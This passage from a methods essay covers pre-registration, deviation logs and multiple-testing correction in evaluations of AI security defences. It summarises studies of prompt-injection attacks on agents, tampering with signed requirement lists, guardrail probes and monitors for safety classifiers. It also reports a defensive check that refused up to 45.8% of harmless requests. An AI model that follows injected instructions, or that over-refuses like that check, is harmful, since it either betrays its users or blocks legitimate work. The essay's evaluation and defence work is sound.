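Another option is to upload ("push") the plan to a public repository, whose host records the time of arrival. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) relies on GitHub's activity log in this way. The repository behind *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is private, so readers have to ask for its log. The commit precedes the result for 83 of that study's 88 registered predictions, but not for two. The other three have no recorded run time. Timestamps from two different machines put the start of their training about a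 minute after the commit, but the machines' clocks could easily differ by that much.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash printed in the paper | The released plan is the file that the authors hashed | When they wrote it |
| Commit in a private repository | The same | Whether the dates and the order of versions are true |
| Hash on a public timestamp service | The file existed by that time | Whether the authors also stamped other plans and kept them secret |
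| Push to a public repository | The plan existed when the host received it | Whether the authors froze other plans elsewhere |
| Registration, with or without an embargo | The plan existed at the time the registry recorded | Whether the authors registered other plans, until those become public |

If plans can stay secret, a team could timestamp one predicting that the filter works in banking and another predicting that it works only in e-mail, then reveal whichever came true. Registries make this harder. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF requires every registration to become public when its embargo ends.

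None of these records rules out an earlier, unreported run. The team could test its filter, register a plan that fits the results and then repeat the experiment.

### Software that enforces the plan

Some researchers add a lock to the program that runs the experiment. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, studied whether a language model critic can improve model-written software tests when given a list of the planted bugs those tests miss. Otterson's program refuses to run unless the protocol file matches the latest committed version byte for byte, which prevents unrecorded edits to a threshold between runs. Otterson could still commit a new protocol and run that, but the commit history would show the change. An author controls the lock and could remove it, so it protects better against carelessness than against fraud.

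*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports that a lock designed to block publication if no earlier plan existed was found never to have been connected. The paper relies instead on the commit date, which it calls "a record, not a gate".

For a second experiment, Otterson pushed the protocol to a public repository before writing the program that would run it. Readers therefore have an outside date for the plan, and the lock makes it unlikely that the runs departed from it by accident. For Xu and Chen's first three studies, readers have to trust the authors about the date. This is no reason to think the results are wrong, but it weakens the claim that those studies were confirmatory. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) combines the strongest parts of both approaches. OSF dated its two registrations, and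 the code would not collect or analyse anything unless it ran unmodified from the frozen version.

Otterson's first experiment shows that freezing a protocol does little to protect against a faulty instrument. The first analysis compared two critics, the model that had written the original tests and a model from another company. With the second critic, the tests caught 217 planted bugs that they missed with the first, and the reverse never happened (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). Otterson had frozen the protocol, but a limit on output length had silently cut off the wordier model's replies, and a review found the fault only after all the counted runs had finished. With the fault corrected and the affected runs repeated where possible, the count was 5 to 0 (p = 0.0625), which did not meet the registered criterion.

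Otterson also published the cost of the discarded runs. The first experiment's receipts came to $11.05, of which $4.23 paid for runs that counted. Bills like these are a partial check on unreported runs, because readers can see whether a team paid for many more model calls than its paper describes.

### How to log a change

Plans nearly always change. In the probe study, Li and colleagues made five deviations from theirs. A useful log entry has a number, a date and the hash of the new plan. It also records what changed and why, which results anyone on the team had already seen, and the new status of every affected claim.

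Whether a claim stays confirmatory after a change to the plan depends on what the team knew when it made the change. Suppose the filter team discovers before any run that one of its 400 banking cases is impossible to complete, and replaces it. Its claims stay confirmatory because no result could have influenced the choice. Now suppose the team finishes the runs on the first model, then finds and corrects a typing error in the disguised instruction. New runs on that model are exploratory because the team has seen how it responds, but tests on the second model, which the team has not yet tested, can stay confirmatory. If the team sees a drop of 9 points and lowers its threshold from 10 to 8, the claim about 8 points is exploratory, and the paper must still report whether the drop met the original threshold of 10.

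Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, kept a log of this kind. They studied systems in which one agent reads the user's request and passes a list of requirements to other agents. An attacker may alter the list on the way. In the defence they tested, ordinary code signs the list cryptographically so the receiver can detect any alteration. The code later checks the final decision against the list. On Qwen3-8B, the share of attacked runs that ended in a decision violating the user's requirements fell from 69.4% with an unsigned, structured message to 9.0% with the signed list.

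| Version and date (2026) | Change | What the researchers knew | Status of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.2, 17–20 October | Plan frozen, field names clarified, a second model (Llama) postponed | Nothing; no model calls yet | Confirmatory for Qwen3-8B; postponing Llama is a disclosed deviation |
| 1.3, 21 October | One rule for reading the model's output and one sentence about format | The first pilot had failed its instrument check | Still confirmatory; hypotheses and scoring unchanged |
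| 1.4 to 1.6, 21 October | Another model, gpt-oss-20b, replaces Llama in a smaller design | Main results for Qwen3-8B | Confirmatory for the new model, though chosen with earlier results in view |
| 1.7 and 1.8, 21 October | A new attack that corrupts the list before signing | Main results for Qwen3-8B | Predictions registered before the new runs |
| 1.9 and 1.10, 10 November | A third model, gemma-4-12b | All earlier results | As for gpt-oss-20b |
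| 1.11, 12 November | An extra check before signing, applied to stored runs | The results of those runs without the check | Registered before the check was applied, but not blind |
| None | Two further analyses, one of them with a new signature method | Everything | Post hoc; no verdict changes |

After a failure in the pilot, version 1.3 changed how the program read answers. Qwen3-8B had wrapped its answers in an extra layer of formatting, and the new rule recovered all 58 of the checker's verdicts that the old rule had rejected. The pilot used separate tasks and produced no estimate of the defence's effect, so the change is less suspicious than it looks. Later, gpt-oss-20b caused a similar problem in 3 of 36 tasks by using a header that the frozen rule did not cover. By then the researchers had seen results that changing the rule would affect, so they left it alone, although this made the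 signed lists look less useful.

Version 1.11 provides the weakest evidence in the registered work. Adding one line to the request had raised the share of unsafe decisions with signed lists from 14.6% to 37.5% on Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% on gemma-4-12b. The extra check cut both rates to zero, but it also refused 45.8% of harmless requests on Qwen3-8B and 22.2% on gemma-4-12b. Chen and colleagues had taken some of the check's word list from the attack's templates, and they call the result a best case. Of the four predictions they froze about the check, two held, one partly held and one failed. The log gives a hash for every version, but a hash does not prove that the date listed beside it is correct.

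An amendment can also commit researchers to stop retrying a run. One of Otterson's runs kept failing for technical reasons. Before the fifth attempt, Otterson logged that if the run failed again, there would be no more attempts and the result would count as missing. The fifth attempt failed, and the paper reports the result as missing.

Rules about deviations can be too blunt. In their fourth study, Xu and Chen had promised to log hashes of the exact text of every request before the first call in the replication stage. Their program instead saved each hash just before its call, and they did not commit the lists in advance. They disclosed this beforehand as a change but did not classify it as a deviation. After they had read the results, Codex, an AI coding tool, found in a review that their plan made every claim merely descriptive if any deviation occurred. They accepted this, so the five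 of twelve claims that had met their criteria became descriptive, although all 8,426 numbers in the analysis stayed the same.

The missing lists could hardly have produced those five results. A better rule would have downgraded only the claims that a deviation could have affected. But Xu and Chen already knew the results, so switching to that rule would have looked like an attempt to rescue their findings.

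### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to rule out secret runs on the confirmatory data before registration. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model is not yet available at registration, nobody outside its developer can have already tried the procedure on it.

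They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, language models judged whether an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. Capable chatbots were not yet public, so the correct share was taken to be 0%. In the second, the models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day was lower in about half the pairs. An unscrupulous researcher might want to report that AI writes many reviews, or that a treatment given between the two days reduced eating.

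Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations that differed in the prompt's wording, its examples, the randomness of the output and the number of items per request. They used 14 models released before they registered on 25 March 2026 and six released later. They counted a configuration as producing a false result if a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of pairs.

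| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Usable combinations of model and configuration that gave a false result | 23 of 197 | 44 of 184 |
| Models on which at least one configuration did so | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| False results that did not carry over to the next model | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| 95% interval for that share | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| False results that carried over in the registered run | 0 of 1 | 1 of 6 |

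A researcher who could try all 11 configurations would have found a false result on most models. The registered run used Grok 4.20, which came out six days after the registration. Seven configurations had given false results on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and one of those seven also gave a false result on Grok 4.20. That is only seven cases, but the proportion agrees with the larger, mostly retrospective comparison.

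Four other configurations gave false results on Grok 4.20 but not on GPT 5.4. Waiting for a newer model therefore protects against false results only if the researcher has to name the configuration in advance. Otherwise, the researcher could search again and find one of these four.

Registration gives only partial protection. In the diary task, 27% of false results carried over to the next model, but the base rate, the share of all usable combinations that gave a false result, was already 24%. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on the next. In the review task, 26% carried over against a base rate of 12%, so some configurations may have had a lasting bias. Registration appears to reduce a dishonest researcher's chances of a false result from those of a wide search to something near the base rate, but not to zero.

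The thresholds are also looser than that of a significance test. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads 31% of the time, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59. Only two of the 44 false results in the diary task reached 59%, and neither reached it again on the next model. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower thresholds to detect small shifts, so their figures measure how far a configuration can push an answer more than how often it yields a publishable p-value.

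They also tested whether a researcher could defeat the protocol by registering the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often in the past. At least 60% of the false results still failed to carry over. Restricting the eligible models to a single company's lowered this minimum to 50%, based on few cases. When they built real differences into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat on the same model did. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have waited 14.5 days on average for an eligible model.

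The filter team could use this protocol to support a general claim, such as "the filter lowers attack success on new models from these four companies", but not to show that the filter protects the model a bank runs today. The test could also turn out to be invalid under the team's own rule, if the next model resists the registered attacks without any filter.

### The dispute over pre-registration

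Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that registration does little for the quality of science. They say a statistical test is informative about a theory only if the theory implies the prediction being tested, and fixing the test in advance does not strengthen a weak link between the two. They also see no reason why registering a plan should lead researchers to better theories. The probe study supports their point about tests, since the probe passed a registered threshold that could not distinguish malicious text from a change in colour and length.

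Defenders can accept all of this. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) give registration the narrower purpose of separating predictions from explanations found after seeing the data. Both can be valuable, but a p-value has its usual meaning only for predictions. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2021) compared registration to random assignment, which is very useful although it is neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science. On this view, readers can use the "preregistered" label to interpret a result, but they must judge the theory separately. Registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist, add some of that judgement.

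The two sides differ more over whether registration also makes researchers think harder. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on this. It presents a two-part form for machine learning. Before training a model, researchers state the question, the data, the measure of success and the methods for comparison. Before using the test data, they state the final model and its settings. Practising machine-learning researchers used the form in an example exercise and discussed it in long interviews. Several might have produced biased estimates without it. This suggests that the form can prevent mistakes, but the study had no comparison group working without it, and the exercise was not a real project with a deadline.

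Another objection is that machine learning has few predictions to register. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) argues that most empirical work in the field is exploratory but presented as confirmatory. That is a reason not to require registration for every paper, but also a reason to label work honestly. Herrmann and colleagues also want the field to do more genuinely confirmatory work. Hofman and colleagues' form allows both kinds, because researchers can explore freely between its two parts. A security team might spend a month trying filters and attacks on development tasks, then run a registered test of the one filter it intends to recommend.

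Labelling an analysis as pre-registered helps only if the label is accurate. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and repeated one another's experiments, with 86% of the replications succeeding. The paper credited practices that included large samples and pre-registration, and stated that its own analyses were pre-registered. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer checked the project's records and found no registration of the analyses behind the main claim. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, citing the inaccurate statement about registration as well as outcome measures and analyses that the authors had chosen with knowledge of the data. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the inaccurate statement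 but disputed the other concerns.

The 16 individual experiments were registered, but the overall analysis, which produced the headline result, was not. A reviewer of a security evaluation should therefore look in the registered plan for the sentence that matches the paper's main claim.

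## Deciding which tests form one family

Evaluators also have to state in the frozen plan which tests form a family, the set of tests they correct together. Corrections for multiple testing become stricter as a family grows, so the results depend on which tests it includes.

Suppose the team with 24 comparisons finds that its filter lowers attack success in one of them with p = 0.01. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests in the family. The result is therefore significant if the family contains three tests (a threshold of 0.0167) but not if it contains all 24 (a threshold of 0.0021).

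The team could defend either family. The family of three might be the tests of the filter in banking on the first model, one for each attack condition, while the family of 24 is all the team's tests of attack success. A team that chooses after seeing p = 0.01 will be tempted to choose three. If it sorts all 24 comparisons into eight families of three and corrects within each, the chance of at least one false difference is still about 33% when neither defence works and the tests are independent. That is lower than the 71% without a correction, but a reader who sees "corrected for multiple comparisons" would expect 5%.

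### Four rules for drawing the line

A team could group its tests into families by table, outcome, paper or claim. The results of the first three rules are shown below. The last column applies to a filter that lowers the true attack success rate from 30% to 18%, tested with 200 attempts with the filter and 200 without. A single uncorrected test would detect that drop about 80% of the time.

| Rule | Families in the example | Threshold for attack success | Chance of detecting the drop |
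|---|---|---|---|
| One family per table, with a table for each defence, suite and model | Eight families of 3 | 0.0167 | 66% |
| One family per table, with a table for each defence | Two families of 12 | 0.0042 | 48% |
| One family per outcome | 24 for attack success, 8 for ordinary usefulness, 24 for usefulness under attack | 0.0021 | 39% |
| One family per paper | All 56 tests | 0.0009 | 30% |

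Grouping tests by table is a poor choice because a team can loosen its thresholds by changing the layout. Grouping them by outcome is better, since attack success and usefulness measure different things, but three families at 5% each leave about a 14% chance that the paper contains at least one false difference. Treating the whole paper as one family limits that chance to 5% but considerably reduces power. Including the 32 usefulness tests, which readers need, would lower the chance of detecting the drop in attack success from 39% to 30%. The team could also recover some of that power by splitting the study into two papers, which would benefit no one else.

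Under the fourth rule, the team starts from the sentence it wants to put in the abstract and counts the tests that could lead it to write that sentence. This rule is the easiest to justify, because the correction matches what the team tells its readers. The team needs to word that sentence with some care.

### "At least one" and "every"

When the disguised instruction is the primary attack condition, each defence has four tests of attack success, one for each combination of suite and model.

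If the team wants to write "the filter works in at least one of these settings", a significant result on any one of the four tests would justify the sentence. If the filter is useless and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 threshold is 18.5%. The team therefore has to correct for four tests, which lowers the threshold for each test to 0.0125.

If the team wants to write "the filter works in all four settings", all four tests must reject the null hypothesis. Suppose the claim is false because the filter does nothing in the e-mail suite on the second model. The team can make the false claim only if the test for that setting rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other three tests to reject as well cannot raise that probability, so the team can run each test at the 5% level without correction.

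This is the intersection-union principle. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980 report; 1982 journal article) proved it for buyers who inspect goods, such as upholstery fabric that must meet nine standards for properties including strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property separately and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. The proof does not require the tests to be independent, which is useful both for fabric, whose properties are hard to model together, and for security evaluations, where comparisons share undefended runs and test cases.

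Berger also showed that the risk can reach 5%. The worst case is a product that narrowly fails one standard and is excellent on all the others. A product that fails every standard is much easier to catch. Four independent tests at the 5% level would all pass a useless filter only about six times in a million.

The filter's falsification criterion already has this form, because the filter must both lower attack success enough and stay within the limit on lost usefulness. Applying the usefulness limit in all four settings adds four requirements to the claim but does not call for a multiple-testing correction.

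Requiring all four tests to be significant reduces power. If the filter lowers attack success from 30% to 18% in all four settings, each test with 200 attempts per side detects the drop about 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, all four detect it only 41% of the time. Raising the joint rate to 80% takes about 320 attempts per side. The weaker claim, that the filter works in at least one setting, is far easier to support. Even at the corrected threshold of 0.0125, at least one of the four tests detects the drop 98% of the time.

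A correction is still necessary when a team makes several claims about "every" setting and would publish any that succeeded. The team has two defences, so it tests each claim at 2.5% instead of 5%. Suppose it obtains these p-values, all for reductions in attack success:

| Defence | Banking, first model | Banking, second model | E-mail, first model | E-mail, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
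| Rewritten prompt | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.0008 | 0.21 |

If all eight tests form one Bonferroni family, the threshold is 0.00625. The prompt then has three significant results and the filter has none, so the prompt looks like the better defence. If the team instead makes one claim per defence, the threshold is 0.025. All four of the filter's p-values are below that, so the team can write that the filter lowers attack success in all four settings. It cannot write this about the prompt, because one of the prompt's p-values is above the threshold, even though the other three are very small.

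Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, tested whether AI agents use fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, on code with a better quality score. They had agents review and fix 465 proposed code changes, once with each of three language models. They registered a claim that would succeed if the estimates for all three models pointed to lower token use and at least two of the three 95% intervals excluded zero. They did not correct for multiple testing because the claim required agreement between models.

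That rule can support a claim about two of the models, but it is slightly too weak for a claim about all three. If the effect were strong on two models and zero on the third, the third estimate would still have the predicted sign half the time, and the claim would then pass. In the actual results, all three intervals excluded zero and the largest p-value was 0.041, which also supports the claim about all three models.

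### When one failure refutes the claim

Security claims are often about every setting because attackers choose where to attack. If a filter protects an agent against instructions in bank documents but not in e-mails, an attacker who can send e-mails will use those. Knowing that the filter works in at least one suite is therefore of little use to a deployer. However, a bank that runs one model only on banking tasks needs only the result for that setting.

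One failure refutes a claim about every setting, but the prompt's p-value of 0.21 does not count as one. It shows only that the team did not detect a drop, and the data may still be consistent with a large one. A refutation under the filter's criterion requires an interval entirely below 10 points.

A team that looks for such a failure in any of four settings also has four chances to find one by luck. If the filter lowers attack success by exactly 10 points in every setting, each 95% interval will fall entirely below 10 points 2.5% of the time, and at least one of four independent intervals will do so about 10% of the time. The claim that the filter fails in at least one setting therefore needs a correction, just as the claim that it works in at least one setting does.

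Refuting an absolute claim doesn't require statistics. If a vendor promises that a confirmation gate stops every unapproved payment, a log showing that one went through disproves the claim, provided the log is accurate.

### Primary, secondary and exploratory tests

A primary outcome is one that a team will use to judge its main claim. Secondary outcomes add detail, but they cannot establish the main claim if the primary outcomes fail to support it. Of the 56 tests in the running example, 16 are primary. Eight of these measure attack success under the disguised instruction, and eight measure ordinary usefulness. The other 40 tests are secondary, and the team puts them in a separate family so that they do not make the primary tests stricter. If the filter fails its primary tests but does very well against split instructions, the team reports that as a secondary finding and a reason for another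 experiment.

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, shows how a family of tests can end up different from the registered one. The study, which concerns reliability rather than security, repeats an earlier experiment on predicting whether a language model will solve a maths problem correctly. At each step of the model's reasoning, a program samples five possible endings and measures how much their answers disagree. The original experiment found that the model was right more often when the disagreement never rose from one step to the next. Cochran used four models and two sets of problems, but registered the main prediction for only one model.

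The registered family had five tests. Two covered the main prediction, one for each set of problems. Two more covered a graded version, in which accuracy falls as the number of rises grows. The fifth covered a filter built from the signal, which Cochran judged by an interval instead of a p-value. Two other registered hypotheses were outside the family. One called only for an estimate, and the other predicted almost no association between the total fall in disagreement and correctness. A correction makes "no association" harder to reject, so it does not protect against error when an author predicts no association.

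The analysis code then omitted the registered correction. An earlier revision of the paper corrected over 16 tests, two for each combination of model and problem set, and 15 of them passed. Correcting over 16 tests instead of five looks more cautious because it lowers every threshold, but the larger family also gave 12 tests from the other models the same status as the registered ones, and it left out the filter. Cochran now writes that it "silently promoted secondary replication cells to primary status". The final version returns to the registered family and lists the omitted correction as a deviation.

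The grouping of tests did not affect any verdict, because the largest of the four registered p-values was 0.0000092. It could have mattered if the p-values had been nearer the threshold. The registration did not specify whether the graded prediction was one test or two, and Cochran counted it as two, the stricter reading. Numbering the tests in the plan would have removed the ambiguity.

Exploratory tests need a family too, although nobody can count them in advance. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues registered a rule that every non-confirmatory analysis would go into one family. It eventually held 42 tests, which they pooled across the three models because they were counting the claims in the paper. They controlled this family's false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false.

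One exploratory result suggested that better code also lowers the cost of the fixing stage on a DeepSeek model. Its p-value was 0.041 before correction and 0.064 after, so Gullstrand Heander and colleagues did not call it significant. In the main test on Claude Sonnet 5, the same p-value of 0.041 had counted in favour of the registered claim. Both verdicts are reasonable, because the Sonnet test was one of three that all had to agree, whereas the DeepSeek result came from one of 42 exploratory tests, any of which could have produced a finding. If the 42 exploratory tests and the three main ones had shared one Bonferroni family, two of the three main results would have failed.

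Even a good plan can leave the boundaries of a family debatable, but a quick calculation will often settle the question. The same study tested whether three "code smells", patterns such as overly complex methods, predict the cost of fixing code. It corrected for three tests within each model, though a reader might prefer one family of nine. Six of the nine results were significant, and their largest corrected p-value was 0.004. Multiplying even that value by nine gives 0.036, so all six remain significant with either choice of family.

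### A family chosen after the results

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor for safety classifiers, which are models that flag harmful prompts. This study is separate from the memory experiment described earlier. The monitor tracks a classifier's scores and raises an alarm when the incoming prompts change in character. The experiment tested each of four classifiers with each of five kinds of change, and its main measure was how quickly the monitor raised the alarm.

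Leong corrected eight highlighted comparisons together and disclosed choosing them after the results were available. Four classifiers and five kinds of change make 20 combinations, which give 190 possible pairs. An author who picks eight interesting comparisons from that many has in effect tested far more than eight, so correcting for eight is not enough. Seven of the comparisons have corrected p-values below 0.01, which is encouraging, but those values are also corrected for only eight tests.

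The eighth comparison tested whether alarms come sooner for one type of classifier than for another when attackers add text optimised to fool the classifiers. Its corrected p-value was initially 0.044, but rose to 0.077 after Leong repaired the detector's code and regenerated all 800 runs. The paper now reports that the result is not significant after correction.

The correction had no effect on this result. Leong used Holm's procedure, which leaves the largest p-value in a family unchanged, and this was the largest. The comparison would have failed even if it had been the only test in its family. The original p-value of 0.044 was fragile, and the repaired code explains only part of the change. The attack texts also differed from those in the first run, and with the new texts and the old code the p-value was already 0.064.

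Leong's disclosure lets readers treat the seven surviving comparisons as exploratory. Without it, the comparisons would have looked like properly corrected confirmatory results.

### Whether correction hides real effects

Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of *Epidemiology*, is the best-known critic of correction. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, Rothman (1990) argued that a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of rejection whether a researcher tests one hypothesis or a billion, and that correction reduces false findings only by causing researchers to miss more real effects. He also rejected the assumption behind correction, the "universal null hypothesis" that chance explains whatever researchers observe. He argued that science assumes nature follows regular laws, and that scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong.

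The cost in missed effects is real. With 200 attempts per side, a correction for 24 tests cuts the chance of detecting the 12-point drop from 80% to 39%. Whether the trade is worth it depends on how many of the defences work:

| Real drops among the 24 comparisons | Average errors without correction | Average errors with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 missed, 0.2 false | 12.2 missed, almost none false |
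| 2 | 0.4 missed, 1.1 false | 1.2 missed, 0.05 false |

If most defences work, Rothman is right that correction produces more errors. If few work, the total number of errors is similar with or without it, but without correction about two in five of the claimed differences are false. Evaluators of new defences rarely know which case applies.

The complaint about the universal null hypothesis is weaker. Frane, in the *Journal of Modern Applied Statistical Methods*, replies that the Bonferroni method and many similar ones limit the chance of a false finding even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. A team can therefore use them without assuming that none of its defences works.

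*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, an article in the *British Medical Journal*, argues that correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. It recommends that researchers simply describe which tests they ran and why. Grouping tests by claim removes much of this problem, because tests that could not have led to a claim do not affect its correction. Evaluators should still describe their tests and report every uncorrected p-value. A bank that cares about one setting can then find the result for that setting without accepting the evaluators' choice of families.

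### Whether only joint claims need correction

Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that researchers need to correct for multiple testing only when they claim that at least one of several hypotheses holds, a position Rubin had set out in a 2021 article. No correction is needed to claim that all of them hold, as Berger proved. In Rubin's view, claims about one hypothesis at a time don't need a correction either, however many others the researcher tests.

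Rubin's web page *multiple testing* gives the example of a study that compares how much people drink by sex (men and women), age (young and old) and nationality (English and Italian). The error rate across all three tests matters only to somebody who wants to claim that at least one difference exists. Other researchers need not worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking".

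So far this supports grouping tests into families by claim, but researchers disagree about what to do when someone runs many tests and then makes a claim about the one that succeeded. In one of Rubin's examples, a researcher obtains p = 0.061, removes an outlier, obtains p = 0.032 and reports only the second test. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo holds that the search for a significant result is part of the procedure. She puts the error rate at up to 9.8% for two tests and 64% for 20. Rubin replies that those figures apply to a joint claim that nobody made, and that the error rate of the reported test is still 5%. Similarly, if officials test 20 athletes for drugs and announce one positive result, testing the others does not make that athlete's test less accurate.

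Rubin is right about the athlete's test. But if all 20 athletes are clean and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one athlete will test positive. Readers of security papers are usually like someone who hears only the announcement of that positive test. If a team names banking on the first model as its question before the experiment, the other 23 comparisons do not weaken the answer. But if the team put that setting in the abstract because it was the one that worked, readers need to know that it was picked from 24 comparisons.

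Rubin's approach also ties the error rate to the claim researchers finally report, not the one they planned. A researcher who planned an "at least one" claim with a correction may, after seeing the data, switch to two individual claims with no correction. Rubin accepts this as a matter of logic, but also accepts that hiding null results can bias the wider conclusions people draw. This freedom to switch is the reason for an evaluator to register the claim along with its tests.

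### Which error costs more

A bank that wrongly believes a defence works may let its agent make payments without human approval, and the mistake lasts until someone exploits it. Claims that a defence works should therefore meet a strict standard. But missing a weakness can be just as harmful, and applying the same standard to tests for weaknesses makes missing one more likely.

Suppose that in one of the 24 comparisons, attacks succeed in 36 of 200 attempts without the rewritten prompt and in 60 of 200 with it. The p-value is 0.005, which is not significant after correction for a family of 24 tests. A team that dismisses the result for that reason may install a prompt that helps attackers.

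Repeating tests works better here than correcting for all 24 comparisons, because new runs are easy to do. The team can test every comparison for harm at the ordinary 5% level, then repeat each one that shows significant harm, using fresh attempts with and without the defence. It reports a weakness only if the second result is also significant in the same direction. If neither defence has any effect, the first round produces 0.6 false warnings on average, and 0.015 remain after the repeat. The team would detect a real rise from 18% to 30% in 64% of cases, compared with 39% under the correction for 24 comparisons.

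The undefended runs also have to be fresh. If the agent happened to resist unusually well in the first set, reusing that set would bias the second test in the same direction.

### Many papers on one benchmark

*Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) showed that false findings can accumulate when many researchers test hypotheses one after another on the same public data. The paper also discusses several corrections and the difficulties of each. The same concern applies to AgentDojo because it is public and popular. If 40 papers each tested one useless defence on it at the 5% level, on average two would report a statistically significant difference.

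A family that covered all 40 papers would have a threshold of 0.00125. The threshold would fall with each new paper, so a finding that passed one year could fail the next without any change in its data. Nobody could count the unpublished attempts either. If each family is defined by a claim, the papers don't need a shared correction, because each makes a claim about its own defence. But a survey or leaderboard that singles out the best of the 40 makes an "at least one" claim, so it should either correct for 40 tests or test the winner again on new cases.

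Reuse also causes a problem that no correction can solve. Teams that use AgentDojo make their own runs, so chance variation between runs is independent, but they all use the same test cases. If the injected instructions happen to contain phrases that keyword filters catch easily, every keyword filter will look good, and ten papers that agree will provide little more evidence than the first. Developers may also tune their defences to the published cases, knowingly or not. *OpenML*, a review of ten years of research with the data-sharing platform of that name, warns that repeated reuse might lead to this kind of overfitting, but its authors know of no documented case. To rule it out, a team can use AgentDojo for comparison with earlier work and test its registered claim on cases it writes after finishing the defence.

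## Correcting for multiple tests

A correction procedure takes the p-values from one family of tests and determines which of them count as significant. It does not fix p-values that were calculated incorrectly. If a team's p-values are too small because it used the wrong test, many false positives will remain after correction.

In *TACET*, Abuah (2026) simulated 2,000 leaderboards, each ranking six systems that were equally good overall but did better on some groups of tasks than on others. Abuah compared all 15 pairs of systems on each leaderboard and counted the leaderboards with at least one false difference.

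| What counts as one independent observation | No correction | Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| Each task | 91% | 66% |
| Each group of tasks | 33% | 1.6% |

Bonferroni's correction with the wrong unit produced twice as many bad leaderboards as no correction with the right one.

### Paired and clustered runs

Evaluators usually run the same test cases with and without a defence. A case that is easy for the attacker tends to be easy both times, and the statistical test should account for this.

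In the first example, attacks succeeded 30 times in 100 without the filter and 18 times in 100 with it, and a test of two proportions gave p = 0.047. Suppose both sets of runs used the same 100 cases. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, ignores the cases that ended the same way both times. If the filter makes no difference, each remaining case is equally likely to have changed in either direction, so the p-value is the probability that fair coin flips would give a split at least as uneven. That probability depends on how many attacks succeeded both with and without the filter.

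| Attack succeeded both times | Only without the filter | Only with the filter | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cases | 14 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 5 cases | 25 | 13 | 0.073 |

The totals are 30 and 18 in both rows, so readers can't check a paired test when a paper reports only totals.

McNemar's test still assumes that the changed cases are independent. In AgentDojo they often are not, because each ordinary task appears in several cases with different attacker goals. Suppose the 16 changed cases in the first row come from only five banking tasks. The filter does better in four of them, by 5, 4, 3 and 2 cases, and worse in the fifth by 2, for a net gain of 12 cases.

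A cluster sign-flip test treats each task as one unit. If the filter makes no difference, each task's result was just as likely to have the opposite sign, which gives 2^5 = 32 equally likely combinations. Six of them have a net gain or loss of at least 12, so p = 6/32 = 0.19. The same data gave p = 0.004 when every case was counted separately. With five tasks, the test cannot reach the 5% level however many attacks the team runs on each, because even a filter that came out ahead in all five would get p = 2/32 = 0.06.

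Ignoring clusters can also make standard errors too small. In simulations with clustered questions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found that the correct standard error of one model's average score was 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that ignored clusters. Doubling a standard error can raise a p-value from 0.003 to 0.14. The problem may be smaller for a paired comparison, because a task that is hard for every attack is hard both with and without the defence, so this shared difficulty cancels in the difference.

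Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, dealt with both pairing and clustering. They tested whether attack success depends on how a benchmark words a threat. For example, they renamed a malicious tool in Agent Security Bench from DNSPoisoning to DNSConfiguration without changing what it does. With neutral names, attack success on GPT-5-mini rose from 36.7% to 48.3%, counting only runs in which the agent never refused.

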